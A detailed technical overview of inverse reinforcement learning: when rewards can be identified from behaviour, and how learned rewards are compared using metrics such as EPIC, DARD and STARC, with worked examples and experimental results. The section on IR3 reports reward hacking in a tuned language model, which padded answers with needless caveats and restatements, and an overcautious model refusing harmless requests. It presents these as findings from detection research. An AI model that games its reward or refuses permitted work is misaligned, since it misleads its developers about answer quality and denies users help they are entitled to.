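A maximum-entropy policy doesn't reveal how much of an action's attraction comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that we can choose any value v(s) for every state, and exactly one reward will then produce both those values and the observed policy. With β equal to 1, it is

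r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Counting gives the same answer. With 100 states and four actions, a reward has 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 are the free values. Magnac and Thesmar proved the equivalent result for economists' models in 2002, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to continuous states and actions.

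Observing choices under a second discount factor can separate an option's immediate reward from the later reward it leads to. Suppose a diner can have a snack now, worth x, or wait one step, with no reward for waiting, for a meal worth y. The log-odds of waiting are γy − x. If γ is 0.9 and the diner waits 69 per cent of the time, then 0.9y − x = 0.8. This fits a snack worth 1 and a meal worth 2, but also a snack worth 0.1 and a meal worth 1. The same diner's choices under a different γ would give a second equation, and the two equations together would determine x and y.

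Now suppose another diner has the same tastes but a γ of 0.5, and waits half the time, so 0.5y − x = 0. Subtracting the two equations gives 0.4y = 0.8, so the meal is worth 2 and the snack 1.

Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior for the same reward under two discount factors, or two transition rules, determines the reward up to an added constant if the two environments differ enough. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, identification fails if shaping in one environment can change the reward in the same way as shaping in the other.

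Even when the reward can be identified in principle, small measurement errors can make the estimate very inaccurate. If the second diner's γ were 0.89, the difference between the equations would be only 0.01y, and an error of 0.01 in the measured log-odds would change the meal's estimated value by 1. The learner must also know both discount factors, which are hard to measure in people.

Some environments reveal more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. Teaching in the first recovers a reward that works in both, while teaching only in the second leaves the reward ambiguous, which can cause failures in the first.

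A deadline can supply the missing information with just one environment. As the deadline approaches, less future reward remains, so the demonstrator's policy changes even though the reward function doesn't. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these changes determine the reward function up to a constant, provided the learner knows the reward at the deadline. When each move has only one possible outcome, these conditions hold if the robot can stay in its starting state and has at least one more step before the deadline than it needs to reach the farthest state.

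It doesn't work if the robot must alternate between, say, a warehouse and a loading bay. Adding 1 to every warehouse reward and subtracting 1/γ from every loading-bay reward then changes nothing, because no policy can affect which of the two the robot is in at a given step.

### Knowing the reward of one action

Economists often assume they know the reward of one reference action in every state. In John Rust's study of bus engines, that action was replacing the engine. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) explains how this assumption determines all the other rewards.

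Suppose a company replaces a new engine 10 per cent of the time and an old one 50 per cent of the time. Replacing an engine leads to a new one next period, and keeping it leads to an old one. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the reward for replacing is 0.

1. Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the values satisfy V(s) = 0.9V(new) − log π(replace | s). For a new engine, V = 0.9V + 2.3, so V is 23.0. For an old engine, V is 0.9 × 23.0 + 0.7 = 21.4.
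2. The value of keeping an engine is V(s) + log π(keep | s), or 22.9 for a new engine and 20.7 for an old one.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of having an old engine next period, 0.9 × 21.4 = 19.3, leaves a reward of 3.6 for keeping a new engine and 1.4 for keeping an old one.

The log-odds alone would give 2.2 and 0. These values understate the immediate benefit of keeping an engine, because the company also considers that it will have an old engine next period.

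Kang calls the assumption a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent, but the assumption can still be false. If replacing an engine costs the same in every state, setting that cost to zero only shifts all the rewards by a constant. If replacing an old engine costs more than replacing a new one, the recovered reward still explains the company's current choices but may mispredict what the company would do if engines aged differently. A reference action also helps with preference data. Zeng and colleagues note that knowing its reward makes the best-fitting reward unique.

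### Preferring simple rewards

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that can change over time, which adds a free value for every state at every step. They narrow the set of possible rewards by assuming that the reward is simple in one of two ways.

One assumption is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. A robot that makes deliveries in the morning and cleans in the afternoon needs only one change. An algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards to find the longest stretch of time in which one fixed reward can explain the policy, then repeats the search from there. Shehab and colleagues proved that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in a reasonable computing time. Several rewards may tie, and the algorithm then picks one.

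The other assumption is that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features. Unlike Abbeel and Ng, Shehab and colleagues don't need a list of features in advance. They arrange the unknown rewards in a table, with a column for each time step, and look for the table of lowest rank, which needs the fewest features. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they solve an easier convex problem instead.

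In grid-world tests, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. This is encouraging for tasks with simple rewards, but a demonstrator with complicated preferences could produce the same behaviour as one with a simple reward.

### Keeping every consistent reward

A learner can also avoid choosing, and instead keep the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the data. For an optimal demonstrator, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* defines it with linear conditions. A reward r belongs to the set if some function v satisfies

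v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state and action, and the demonstrator's expected return equals the average of v over the starting states. The inequality means that no policy can return more than v, so a demonstrator who achieves v must be optimal. A limit on the size of the rewards removes the ambiguity of scale. Since all the conditions are linear, a linear program can search the set.

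In the robot example, suppose we know every reward except the mud penalty, which lies between −1 and 1 (a negative penalty would be a bonus). An optimal demonstrator who takes the corridor rules out the bonuses, leaving penalties from 0 to 1. A worse demonstrator can narrow the range further. If another operator takes the yard and we know this lowers the return by at most 0.3, the penalty must be between 0 and 0.3. The rewards that remain possible are always those consistent with every demonstrator.

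A robot needs one reward to optimise, and Shehab and colleagues note that there is no general agreement on how to choose it. A method that maximises the demonstrated route's advantage picks 0.3 from the range between 0 and 0.3. The method in the 2025 work on reward centroids picks a central member, here 0.15, and one that favours small rewards picks 0, which makes the two routes tie. The demonstrations support all three values equally well, so the choice reflects the method's selection rule rather than evidence about the demonstrator.

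### When the environment changes

Some ambiguities in the reward don't affect behaviour in the original environment but do in a new one. If the robot has to take either the corridor or the yard, mud penalties of 0.5 and 500 rank all policies the same way. If the corridor closes and the robot can stay at the door instead, the two penalties lead to different choices.

Redistribution can be just as harmful. Suppose new tyres raise the slippery ramp's success rate from 50 to 90 per cent. With the true rewards of 3 and −3, the ramp's expected return rises from 0 to 2.4, which beats the lift's return of 1. If the learner had recovered −3 and 3 instead, the ramp's expected return would fall to −2.4. Rewards of 125 and −125 would also have fitted the old data, and would now give an expected return of 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, the learned reward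 for an action can have any average under the new probabilities.

This proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, redistribution can't change anything, but shaping can cause problems. Suppose the robot's 0.5 penalty is for turning right, wherever the turn leads, and the learner has recovered the shaped rewards of −1 for turning left into the corridor and 1.2 for turning right into the yard. Builders then reroute the right turn to lead to the corridor too, where the move to the dock has a reward of 1.

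Turning left is still better by 0.5 under the true reward. But the learned reward gives turning left a return of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 and turning right a return of 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, so the robot turns right. The 1.2 includes the potential of the yard, which the robot no longer enters. If the learner had stored the potentials separately, it could recalculate the reward for turning right into the corridor as −0.5 + 0 − 1 = −1.5, and the robot would turn left.

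Potential shaping of complete moves, including the next state, is therefore safe when the transitions change, but only if the discount factor stays the same. If γ drops to 0.5, the shaped returns in the original robot example are −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for the corridor and 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 for the yard. The true returns are 0.5 and 0, so the robot would choose the yard even though the corridor is better.

Comparing whole trajectories has an advantage here because a person can compare a successful trip up the ramp with a failed one. With unlimited data and the right noise model, these comparisons rule out redistribution of reward among reachable outcomes. The learned reward then transfers to new transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same and the new environment includes no moves that were unreachable before.

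Demonstrations from several environments can also make the reward transferable, even if they don't determine it completely. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that the reward transfers if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

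## Measuring how well a reward was recovered

Comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers without changing which behaviour is best. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal, but maximising one produces the opposite behaviour to maximising the other. Skalse and colleagues give both cases as reasons not to use the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards.

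*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders the alternative measures from weak to strong. The weakest only requires the learned reward to identify the right action, while the strongest require it to match the whole structure of the true reward.

Nearly all of these measures need the true reward, which is rarely available outside simulations and games. For other cases, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) suggests grouping similar rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in the larger groups. Agreement between methods is some evidence that a reward is correct, but methods that share a wrong assumption can also agree on a wrong reward.

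### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

The oldest test trains a policy on the learned reward and measures its return under the true reward. A return of 0.4 means little on its own, so researchers often report the expected value difference, or regret, which is the best possible true return minus the true return of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. In the delivery robot example, the expected value difference is 0.5 for a learned reward that favours the yard and 0 for any that favours the corridor.

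One way to test a recovered reward is to train a policy on it and measure the policy's return under the true reward. This measures what a robot's owner cares about, but the return can be low even when the recovered reward is perfect if the learning algorithm can't find a good policy. A weak algorithm can also make a bad reward look safe by never finding the behaviour that exploits it. Exact planning avoids both problems, but it requires a small environment with known transitions.

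The expected value difference also takes only the best policy into account. Suppose the true penalty for mud is 0.5 and the learned penalty is 2. The corridor is best under both, so the difference is 0. But a Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 takes the corridor 62 per cent of the time under the true penalty and 88 per cent under the learned one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* captures such differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two noisy policies, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between their action probabilities. The divergence is 0.22 here, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same.

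### Comparing scores and rankings

Training a policy takes time, so many researchers compare the recovered reward directly with the true one on a sample of states, actions or trajectories. Suppose an agent can choose one of five states, with true rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

| Learned rewards | Pairs in the right order | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Pearson correlation | Share of range lost |
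|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 4 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4.1, 4 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 10 | 40% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0% |

In the top row, the learned reward swaps the best two states. Nine of the ten pairs are still in the right order, so accuracy on comparisons is 90 per cent. Kendall's tau is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Spearman's rho uses the difference d between each state's two ranks:

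rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Two states have each moved by one rank, so rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The agent chooses the state worth 4 instead of the one worth 10, losing 6 of the 9 points between the worst choice and the best, even though all three figures look good.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the numbers follow a straight line. It is only 0.28 here because it reflects how far 10 lies above the rest. In the middle row, the learned reward gives the top two states almost equal scores, and the correlation rises to 0.75 even though the agent makes the same high-loss mistake. In the bottom row, the four lowest states are in reverse order and the rank correlations are no better than chance, yet the agent loses nothing. Correlations can mislead in this way because they average over the whole sample, while an optimiser picks only the highest-scoring state.

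The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of metric. High accuracy on held-out comparisons shows that a reward is right about data like the test set. Skalse and colleagues object that training a policy on the reward changes the data, because training moves the policy toward high-scoring states, which may be rare or missing in the test set.

Comparing whole trajectories brings the test closer to what a policy maximises. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it in place of a trained policy's return, because training in its environments is resource-intensive and finding an optimal policy is intractable. It also argues that using many varied trajectories tests the reward on bad trajectories as well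 as the best ones. The coefficient can vary a lot between tasks. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), one preference-learning method scored 0.88 on a running task and 0.35 on a standing task, on trajectories generated during training.

Chen and colleagues used several of these measures on their loop-free method and eight alternatives. On mazes and a simulated kitchen, they trained a policy on each learned reward and counted successes in the original task. On block pushing and pen turning, which have more dimensions, they collected equal numbers of good and bad trajectories and checked whether each reward distinguished between them. They also calculated Pearson and Spearman correlations between the learned and true rewards on the same states and actions.

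The measures sometimes gave conflicting results. On block pushing, one offline method's reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 and a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the true reward, but it classified only 43 per cent of trajectories correctly, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Small errors at each step can add up over a trajectory, which may explain the gap. Different methods also had the highest Pearson and Spearman correlations on that task.

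### When an equivalent reward looks wrong

Potential shaping can also make correlations between individual rewards misleading. In the delivery robot example, the four moves have true rewards of 0, 1, −0.5 and 1, and shaped rewards of −1, 1, 1.2 and −2. Their Pearson correlation is −0.37. By this measure, the shaped reward is worse than random numbers, even though it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward.

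Trajectory rankings avoid this problem if all the trajectories start in the same state and run until the task ends. Otherwise, the potentials of the first and last states can change the ranking.

Tran and colleagues handle shaping differently. They assume that a known weighted average of the rewards for the actions in each state is fixed in advance. This leaves no freedom to shape the reward, so they can use a plain Pearson correlation. This approach works because they built the tasks and can put the true rewards into the same form.

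### Retraining in a changed environment

The learned reward in the bottom row of the five-state table passes any test based on the best choice. But if the state worth 10 closes, the agent moves to the state with the next highest learned score, which is the worst of the remaining four. Gleave and colleagues use a three-state version of this example to argue that testing a policy in the environment where the reward was learned produces false positives. The remedy is to change the environment, train or plan again with the same learned reward, and measure the true return in the new environment.

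Tran and colleagues applied this test to a simulated recommendation service whose users tire of topics they see often. Each simulated user has its own reward, and its recorded choices cover only some of the states. The researchers calculated the correlation between the recovered and true rewards separately for states that a user had visited and for states that only other users had visited. With 128 users, their method, which pools data across users, had a correlation of 0.78 in the states a user had not visited, compared with 0.18 for fitting each user separately.

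They then made each user's favourite genre increasingly scarce, planned again with the learned rewards, and compared the true returns with the best possible returns. Behaviour cloning and a standard IRL method called IQ-Learn were competitive with the pooled method when the service was unchanged, so a test in the original environment would have missed most of the difference. Cloning got worse as the service changed. For every 10 percentage points more time users spent in states missing from their own records, normalised return fell by about 17 points for IQ-Learn and 18 for the separate fits. The pooled method showed no clear change.

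The design also kept planning errors out of the results, because the recommendation service was small enough for exact planning. Tran and colleagues left their driving and navigation tasks out of this test partly because errors from approximate planning would have been mixed with errors in the reward. A transfer test still covers only the changes that the researchers thought of. Removing users' favourite genre, for example, shows little about what would happen if they stopped getting tired of topics.

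### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues wanted a measure that would be informative about untested environments. Their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) compares two reward functions without training a policy.

1. Remove shaping. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) with

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

   where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random.
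2. Normalise. Sample a set of moves and calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which ignores their scale.
3. Take the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The adjustment estimates a state's potential from the average reward for jumping from it to a random state. Take the robot's move from the door to the yard, which has a shaped reward of 1.2. If we apply the reward rule to jumps between any two of the four states, the average shaped reward is 0.025 for a jump from the door, −1.975 for a jump from the yard and 0.025 overall. The adjusted reward is therefore

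1.2 + 0.9 × (−1.975) − 0.025 − 0.9 × 0.025 = −0.625.

Under the original reward, the average jump is worth 0.125 from every state, so the same calculation turns −0.5 into −0.625, which matches the result for the shaped reward. The results match for every move, so the distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains why this calls for a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different things. Under a true metric, the distance between the original reward and its shaped version would have to be greater than zero. When a reward depends only on the state, the adjustment makes no difference and EPIC reduces to the Pearson correlation between the two rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shortcut to score predicted rewards on its benchmark. The rewards in the top row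 of the five-state table have an EPIC distance of 0.6 from the true ones if all states are equally likely in the sample.

Gleave and colleagues proved that following the learned reward's best policy loses at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how well the sampled moves cover those of the two optimal policies. The result holds for any transition rule, given enough coverage, and the loss goes to zero with D. In practice the limit is loose. With γ at 0.9, and K and ‖R‖ both equal to 1, a distance of only 0.01 still allows a loss of 1.6.

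EPIC has become a common check on learned rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its training reduced the EPIC distance between vision-language reward models and the true reward in every environment tested. The policies also learned faster, and the smaller distances suggest that shaping alone does not explain the improvement.

### DARD and impossible moves

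The random jumps in EPIC include many impossible moves, such as one from the dock straight to the corridor. Someone who wrote a reward function by hand can say what reward it gives for such a move, but a neural network has not been trained on any. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room, for which a learned reward could be almost anything.

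Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), replaces the random jumps with likely next moves. It uses

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that a random action could reach from s, and S″ is one that a random action could reach from s′. The Pearson distance then follows as in EPIC. The transition model that supplies these states can itself be learned.

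Wulfe and colleagues tested the EPIC and DARD distances on a simulated robot arm. A policy trained on a reward fitted directly to a shaped version of the true one earned a return of 82, as good as training on the true reward. A policy trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 33. EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order, with distances of 0.18 for the good reward and 0.17 for the poor one. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.05 and 0.06, but the gap was small given the large difference in performance.

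DARD also works badly when neighbouring moves have nearly equal rewards, such as when a robot takes many small steps and earns slightly more the closer it gets to its goal. The adjustment then subtracts most of the real signal and leaves the network's noise. DARD does not completely avoid impossible moves either, because S″ may be out of reach from S′. Skalse and colleagues note that nobody has proved a limit on regret for DARD.

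### STARC

Skalse and colleagues designed a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), so that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. This requires removing differences caused by redistributing reward over next states, as well as those caused by shaping.

1. Pick any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and let V be its value under the reward in question. Replace each reward with

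   C(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

   where the average runs over the real outcomes of action a.
2. Divide the adjusted rewards by their overall size, for example the square root of the sum of their squares. If they are all zero, leave them alone.
3. Take an ordinary distance between the two results.

In the robot example, a random policy has a value of 0.65 at the door and 1 in the corridor and the yard. The reward for moving to the corridor becomes 0 − 0.65 + 0.9 = 0.25, the reward for moving to the yard becomes −0.5 − 0.65 + 0.9 = −0.25, and the rewards for moving to the dock become 0. The shaped reward gives the same four numbers. After step 2, the moves from the door to the corridor and the yard are worth 0.71 and −0.71, from which we can learn only that the corridor is better.

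Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward, and let d be the STARC distance between the true and learned rewards. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that the learned reward ranks at least as high. The loss is then limited by

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d.

There is also at least one such pair of policies for which

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d.

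U and L are positive constants that don't depend on the two rewards. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance guarantees that some replacement would cause a large loss. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The theorems don't guarantee that U is small, so a distance of, say, 0.1 has no fixed meaning across environments.

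These bounds measure the loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. EPIC's bound uses the size of the reward instead, which is the main objection to it. Suppose docking gives a reward of 1,000 and the robot has to take either the corridor or the yard. The true reward subtracts 0.5 for the yard, while the learned reward subtracts 0.5 for the corridor. With jumps between all states equally likely, the EPIC distance is about 0.0004, because the docking reward dominates the correlation. But every trip ends at the dock, so the robot can affect only the route, and the learned reward makes it choose the wrong one every time. The STARC distance in this example is as large as it can be. Skalse and colleagues also prove that some rewards with a positive EPIC distance order policies identically in every environment.

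EPIC has an advantage when the environment may change. Mud penalties of 0.5 and 500 have an EPIC distance of 0.41, but their STARC distance is 0 as long as the robot must choose between the corridor and the yard. The STARC distance therefore doesn't reflect the different behaviour that the two penalties can produce if the corridor closes. Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the STARC distance for the environment where the reward will be used, which requires sampling moves there but not knowing the exact transition rule. Gleave and colleagues concede that no distance can set a minimum loss for every environment. For example, if actions had no effect on where an agent went next, every reward in their comparison would do equally well.

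### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions each. For every pair, they calculated the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other and checked how well 223 measures tracked that regret.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, same norms | 0.856 |
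| STARC, sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

The three upper rows use the Euclidean norm both to normalise rewards and to measure the distance between them, so they differ only in how they adjust the rewards. STARC's adjustment did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 comparisons that used the same norms. The choice of norms also matters, since one based on the largest single value reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052. These results are good evidence for STARC in environments where it can be calculated exactly.

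In larger environments, the distance between rewards has to be estimated. In Reacher, a simulated arm with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from the true reward to a shaped version of it at 0.90, although the real distance is 0. Their estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, weaker target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which cannot cancel out when absolute differences are added. The order is right, so the estimates can rank candidates, but a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected the shaped reward, which is equivalent to the true one.

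In a larger practical test, EPIC distance could separate sensible rewards from random ones but was not precise enough to choose between sensible ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and revises the code. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the ones supplied with the benchmark, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Among these fairly close rewards, however, the distance's Spearman correlation with the benchmark score was only −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks. Policies also had a limited training budget, so how easy a reward was to learn from may have mattered more than how accurate it was.

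The same study shows that the "true" reward can itself be a poor standard. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies earned a similar amount by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A learned reward that matched this reference perfectly would pass every test described so far, but a robot trained on it could still learn to move in these ways.

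### Reconstructing the reward of a language model

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines direct comparisons with retraining to find out what a language model learned to pursue when its developers tuned it with a reward model. Such tuning can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without giving better answers, for instance by writing longer ones.

IR3 needs only responses from the model before and after tuning. For each prompt, it mixes one response from the tuned model with four from the untuned one, and trains a reward R to pick out the tuned response:

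P(response i is the tuned one) = exp Rᵢ / Σ exp Rⱼ.

This model extends the logistic model of comparisons from two options to five. If the four untuned responses score 0 and the tuned one scores 2, the tuned one has a probability of e² / (e² + 4), or 65 per cent. The formula follows from the maximum-entropy assumption that tuning multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its reward.

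To test the method, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on five known reward models in turn, treating each as the true reward.

| Measure | Range over five reward models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.81–0.89 | 0.865 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.86–0.91 | 0.885 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 83.8–87.8% | 85.8% |
| Overlap between the top tenths | 88.9–93.2% | 91.1% |

The paper's abstract reports a correlation of 0.89, which fits the Pearson average but is the highest of the five Spearman results. The overlap measure counts how many responses are in the top-scoring tenth under both rewards. This addresses the weakness in the five-state example, because a policy ends up at high-scoring responses, where reward hacking happens.

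Beigi and colleagues then trained the untuned model again, this time on the reconstructed reward, and ran four checks on the result.

- The KL divergence between the retrained model and the original tuned model averaged 0.026.
- The retrained model earned 0.14 less of the true reward on average, with a largest gap of 0.26.
- GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred its answers to the tuned model's 48.0 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean that it could not tell them apart.
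- On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics it scored 53.7 and 42.4, compared with 54.1 and 42.7 for the tuned model.

The untuned model provides a baseline for these figures. In a separate comparison, it earned a true reward of 2.15, compared with 4.41 for the retrained model and 4.55 for the tuned model, so the reconstructed reward recovered about 94 per cent of the improvement. The untuned model won only 18.2 per cent of the judge's comparisons. The KL result is less impressive than it looks, because the untuned model's divergence was only 0.046 and retraining removed about half of it. The knowledge and mathematics scores can show that retraining did no damage, but they are weak evidence that the reward is right.

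The comparison also included direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy to favour the tuned responses without building a separate reward. It did slightly better, with a true reward of 4.52 and a win rate of 49.6 per cent. The reason to reconstruct a reward is therefore to inspect it. IR3 breaks the reward network's internal activity into simple features and looks for those that contribute unusually strongly on known examples of hacking. In a model that had learned to write too much, it found 22 such features, including needless caveats and restatements. Scores based on the flagged features ranked a hacked response above a clean one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the type of hacking. Penalising such features in an overcautious model cut its refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent.

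This is useful evidence that the reconstruction captured something real, but it has limits. Finding the features takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, so someone has to know beforehand what the hacking looks like. All four retraining checks also started from the same untuned model that supplied the comparison responses, which is like testing the delivery robot in its original building. A reward could pass these checks and still give poor guidance to a model that writes very different answers.

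## The models tested on the same demonstrations

Few experiments compare several kinds of reward model on the same demonstrations. Burke and colleagues did so for temporal ranking, maximum entropy and the time-linear model, first with demonstrators who knew where the target was and then with demonstrators who had to search for it. The journal version (*Autonomous Robots*, 2023) also covers T-REX, D-REX and a set of standard control tasks.

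### Grid worlds

The first tests used an agent moving up, down, left or right on a grid. The true reward peaks at a target cell and falls off around it in a bell curve. Burke and colleagues made 100 random layouts with different targets. For each layout, every method inferred a reward from five demonstrations that began in random cells. The researchers then used value iteration, an exact planning method, to find the best policy for each inferred reward, and ran that policy 100 times to measure how much true reward it collected. Because the planning was exact, a low score points to a poor inferred reward.

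Direct demonstrations went straight to the target. Exploratory demonstrations came from a search algorithm that was not given the target's location and sometimes covered much of the grid before finding it.

| Method | Return, direct demonstrations | Return, exploratory demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal ranking | 9.51 ± 4.92 | 7.42 ± 4.82 |
| Maximum entropy | 9.58 ± 4.90 | 3.31 ± 4.24 |
| Time-linear | 7.39 ± 5.72 | 2.77 ± 4.30 |
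| D-REX | – | 0.49 ± 2.10 |
| T-REX | – | 0.42 ± 1.59 |

Exploration reduced the return of temporal ranking by 22 per cent, of maximum entropy by 65 per cent and of the time-linear model by 63 per cent. All three methods used a Gaussian process for the reward, so the differences between them come mainly from their assumptions about behaviour.

The spreads are large, but an average over 100 layouts is much more precise than a single result. If the spreads are standard deviations and we count only the layouts as independent, each of the top three averages has a standard error of about 0.5. The gap of 4.1 between temporal ranking and maximum entropy on exploratory demonstrations is then more than six times its standard error. Their gap of 0.07 on direct demonstrations is negligible. The gap of 0.54 between maximum entropy and the time-linear model on exploratory demonstrations is also negligible,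 so this test doesn't show which of those two works better on them.

The time-linear model fell behind even when the demonstrators went straight to the target. Burke and colleagues attribute this to the model spreading reward too evenly along each demonstration. Different starting points may also have hurt it. Suppose one demonstration takes ten moves, and another starts on the same path, two moves from the target. The cell two moves away gets a label of 0.8 in the first demonstration and 0 in the second, an average of 0.4. The cell before it appears only in the first demonstration and gets 0.7, so the score drops when the agent moves one cell closer to the target. Temporal ranking avoids this because it compares cells only within a demonstration.

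### Longer and more numerous demonstrations

Burke and colleagues then generated 100 demonstrations in a single layout, sorted them by length and trained each method on groups of ten. Longer demonstrations contained more searching. Maximum entropy's returns dropped quickly as length increased, and D-REX also failed on the groups with more searching. Temporal ranking did well on both short and long demonstrations, and failed only when the demonstrations never reached the target.

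T-REX did badly in this test, but the design put it at a serious disadvantage. It needs demonstrations ranked by quality, and Burke and colleagues ranked them by length as a rough substitute. This put similar demonstrations together, which left few differences for T-REX to learn from. T-REX improved substantially in a further test with more demonstrations and a good mixture of direct and exploratory ones. Maximum entropy and D-REX still depended heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, while temporal ranking needed only a few demonstrations.

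Burke and colleagues attribute T-REX's low score in the main test to having only five demonstrations. The length labels may also have contributed. If shorter demonstrations count as better, a reward of −1 in every cell reproduces the whole ranking, since a five-step demonstration returns −5 and a twenty-step one −20. That reward contains no information about where the target is.

Trajectory ranking can work with five demonstrations in an easier setting. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) tested Bayesian REX, a relative of T-REX that estimates a range of plausible rewards instead of one. It compared this method with Bayesian IRL, which assumes the demonstrator usually picks good actions. Both methods received ranked, suboptimal demonstrations in 100 random six-by-six grids with four features. The table gives the average policy loss, so lower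 is better.

| Demonstrations | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian REX |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.51 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 3.32 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 3.08 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 3.16 | 0.01 |

More demonstrations did little for Bayesian IRL, because it assumes the demonstrated behaviour is good and extra examples of bad behaviour don't correct that assumption. Bayesian REX did significantly better even than a version of Bayesian IRL that was given labels for the good and bad demonstrations. Its task was simpler than T-REX's, since it had to weigh four features rather than locate a target among all the cells of a grid. Still, the result suggests that T-REX's score of 0.42 reflects its labels and the difficulty of its task more than a general weakness of ranking trajectories.

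### Ultrasound images and human judgments

The main study used a robot arm and an artificial patient, a soft plastic container of ultrasound gel measuring 200 by 150 by 150 millimetres. A blob of Blu Tack about 30 by 20 millimetres represented a tumour. A person guided the arm by hand through ten demonstrations. They could not see the target from outside, so they had to find it on the ultrasound monitor while adjusting the pressure and working around air pockets. The methods learned only from the images.

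To check the learned rewards, Burke and colleagues collected 5,000 human judgments about which of two images was better, covering about 5,000 images from ten demonstrations. They used an earlier image-ranking model to turn the judgments into a single ordering of the images, then calculated Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho between this ordering and each learned reward. They plot the correlations but don't list the values.

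Temporal ranking matched human judgments most closely and did better than the time-linear model. T-REX, again with length as its label, did much better than maximum entropy but did not recover the underlying reward. Maximum entropy failed with both a Gaussian process and a deep network. A simple method that scored images by their similarity to a demonstration's final image was somewhat effective.

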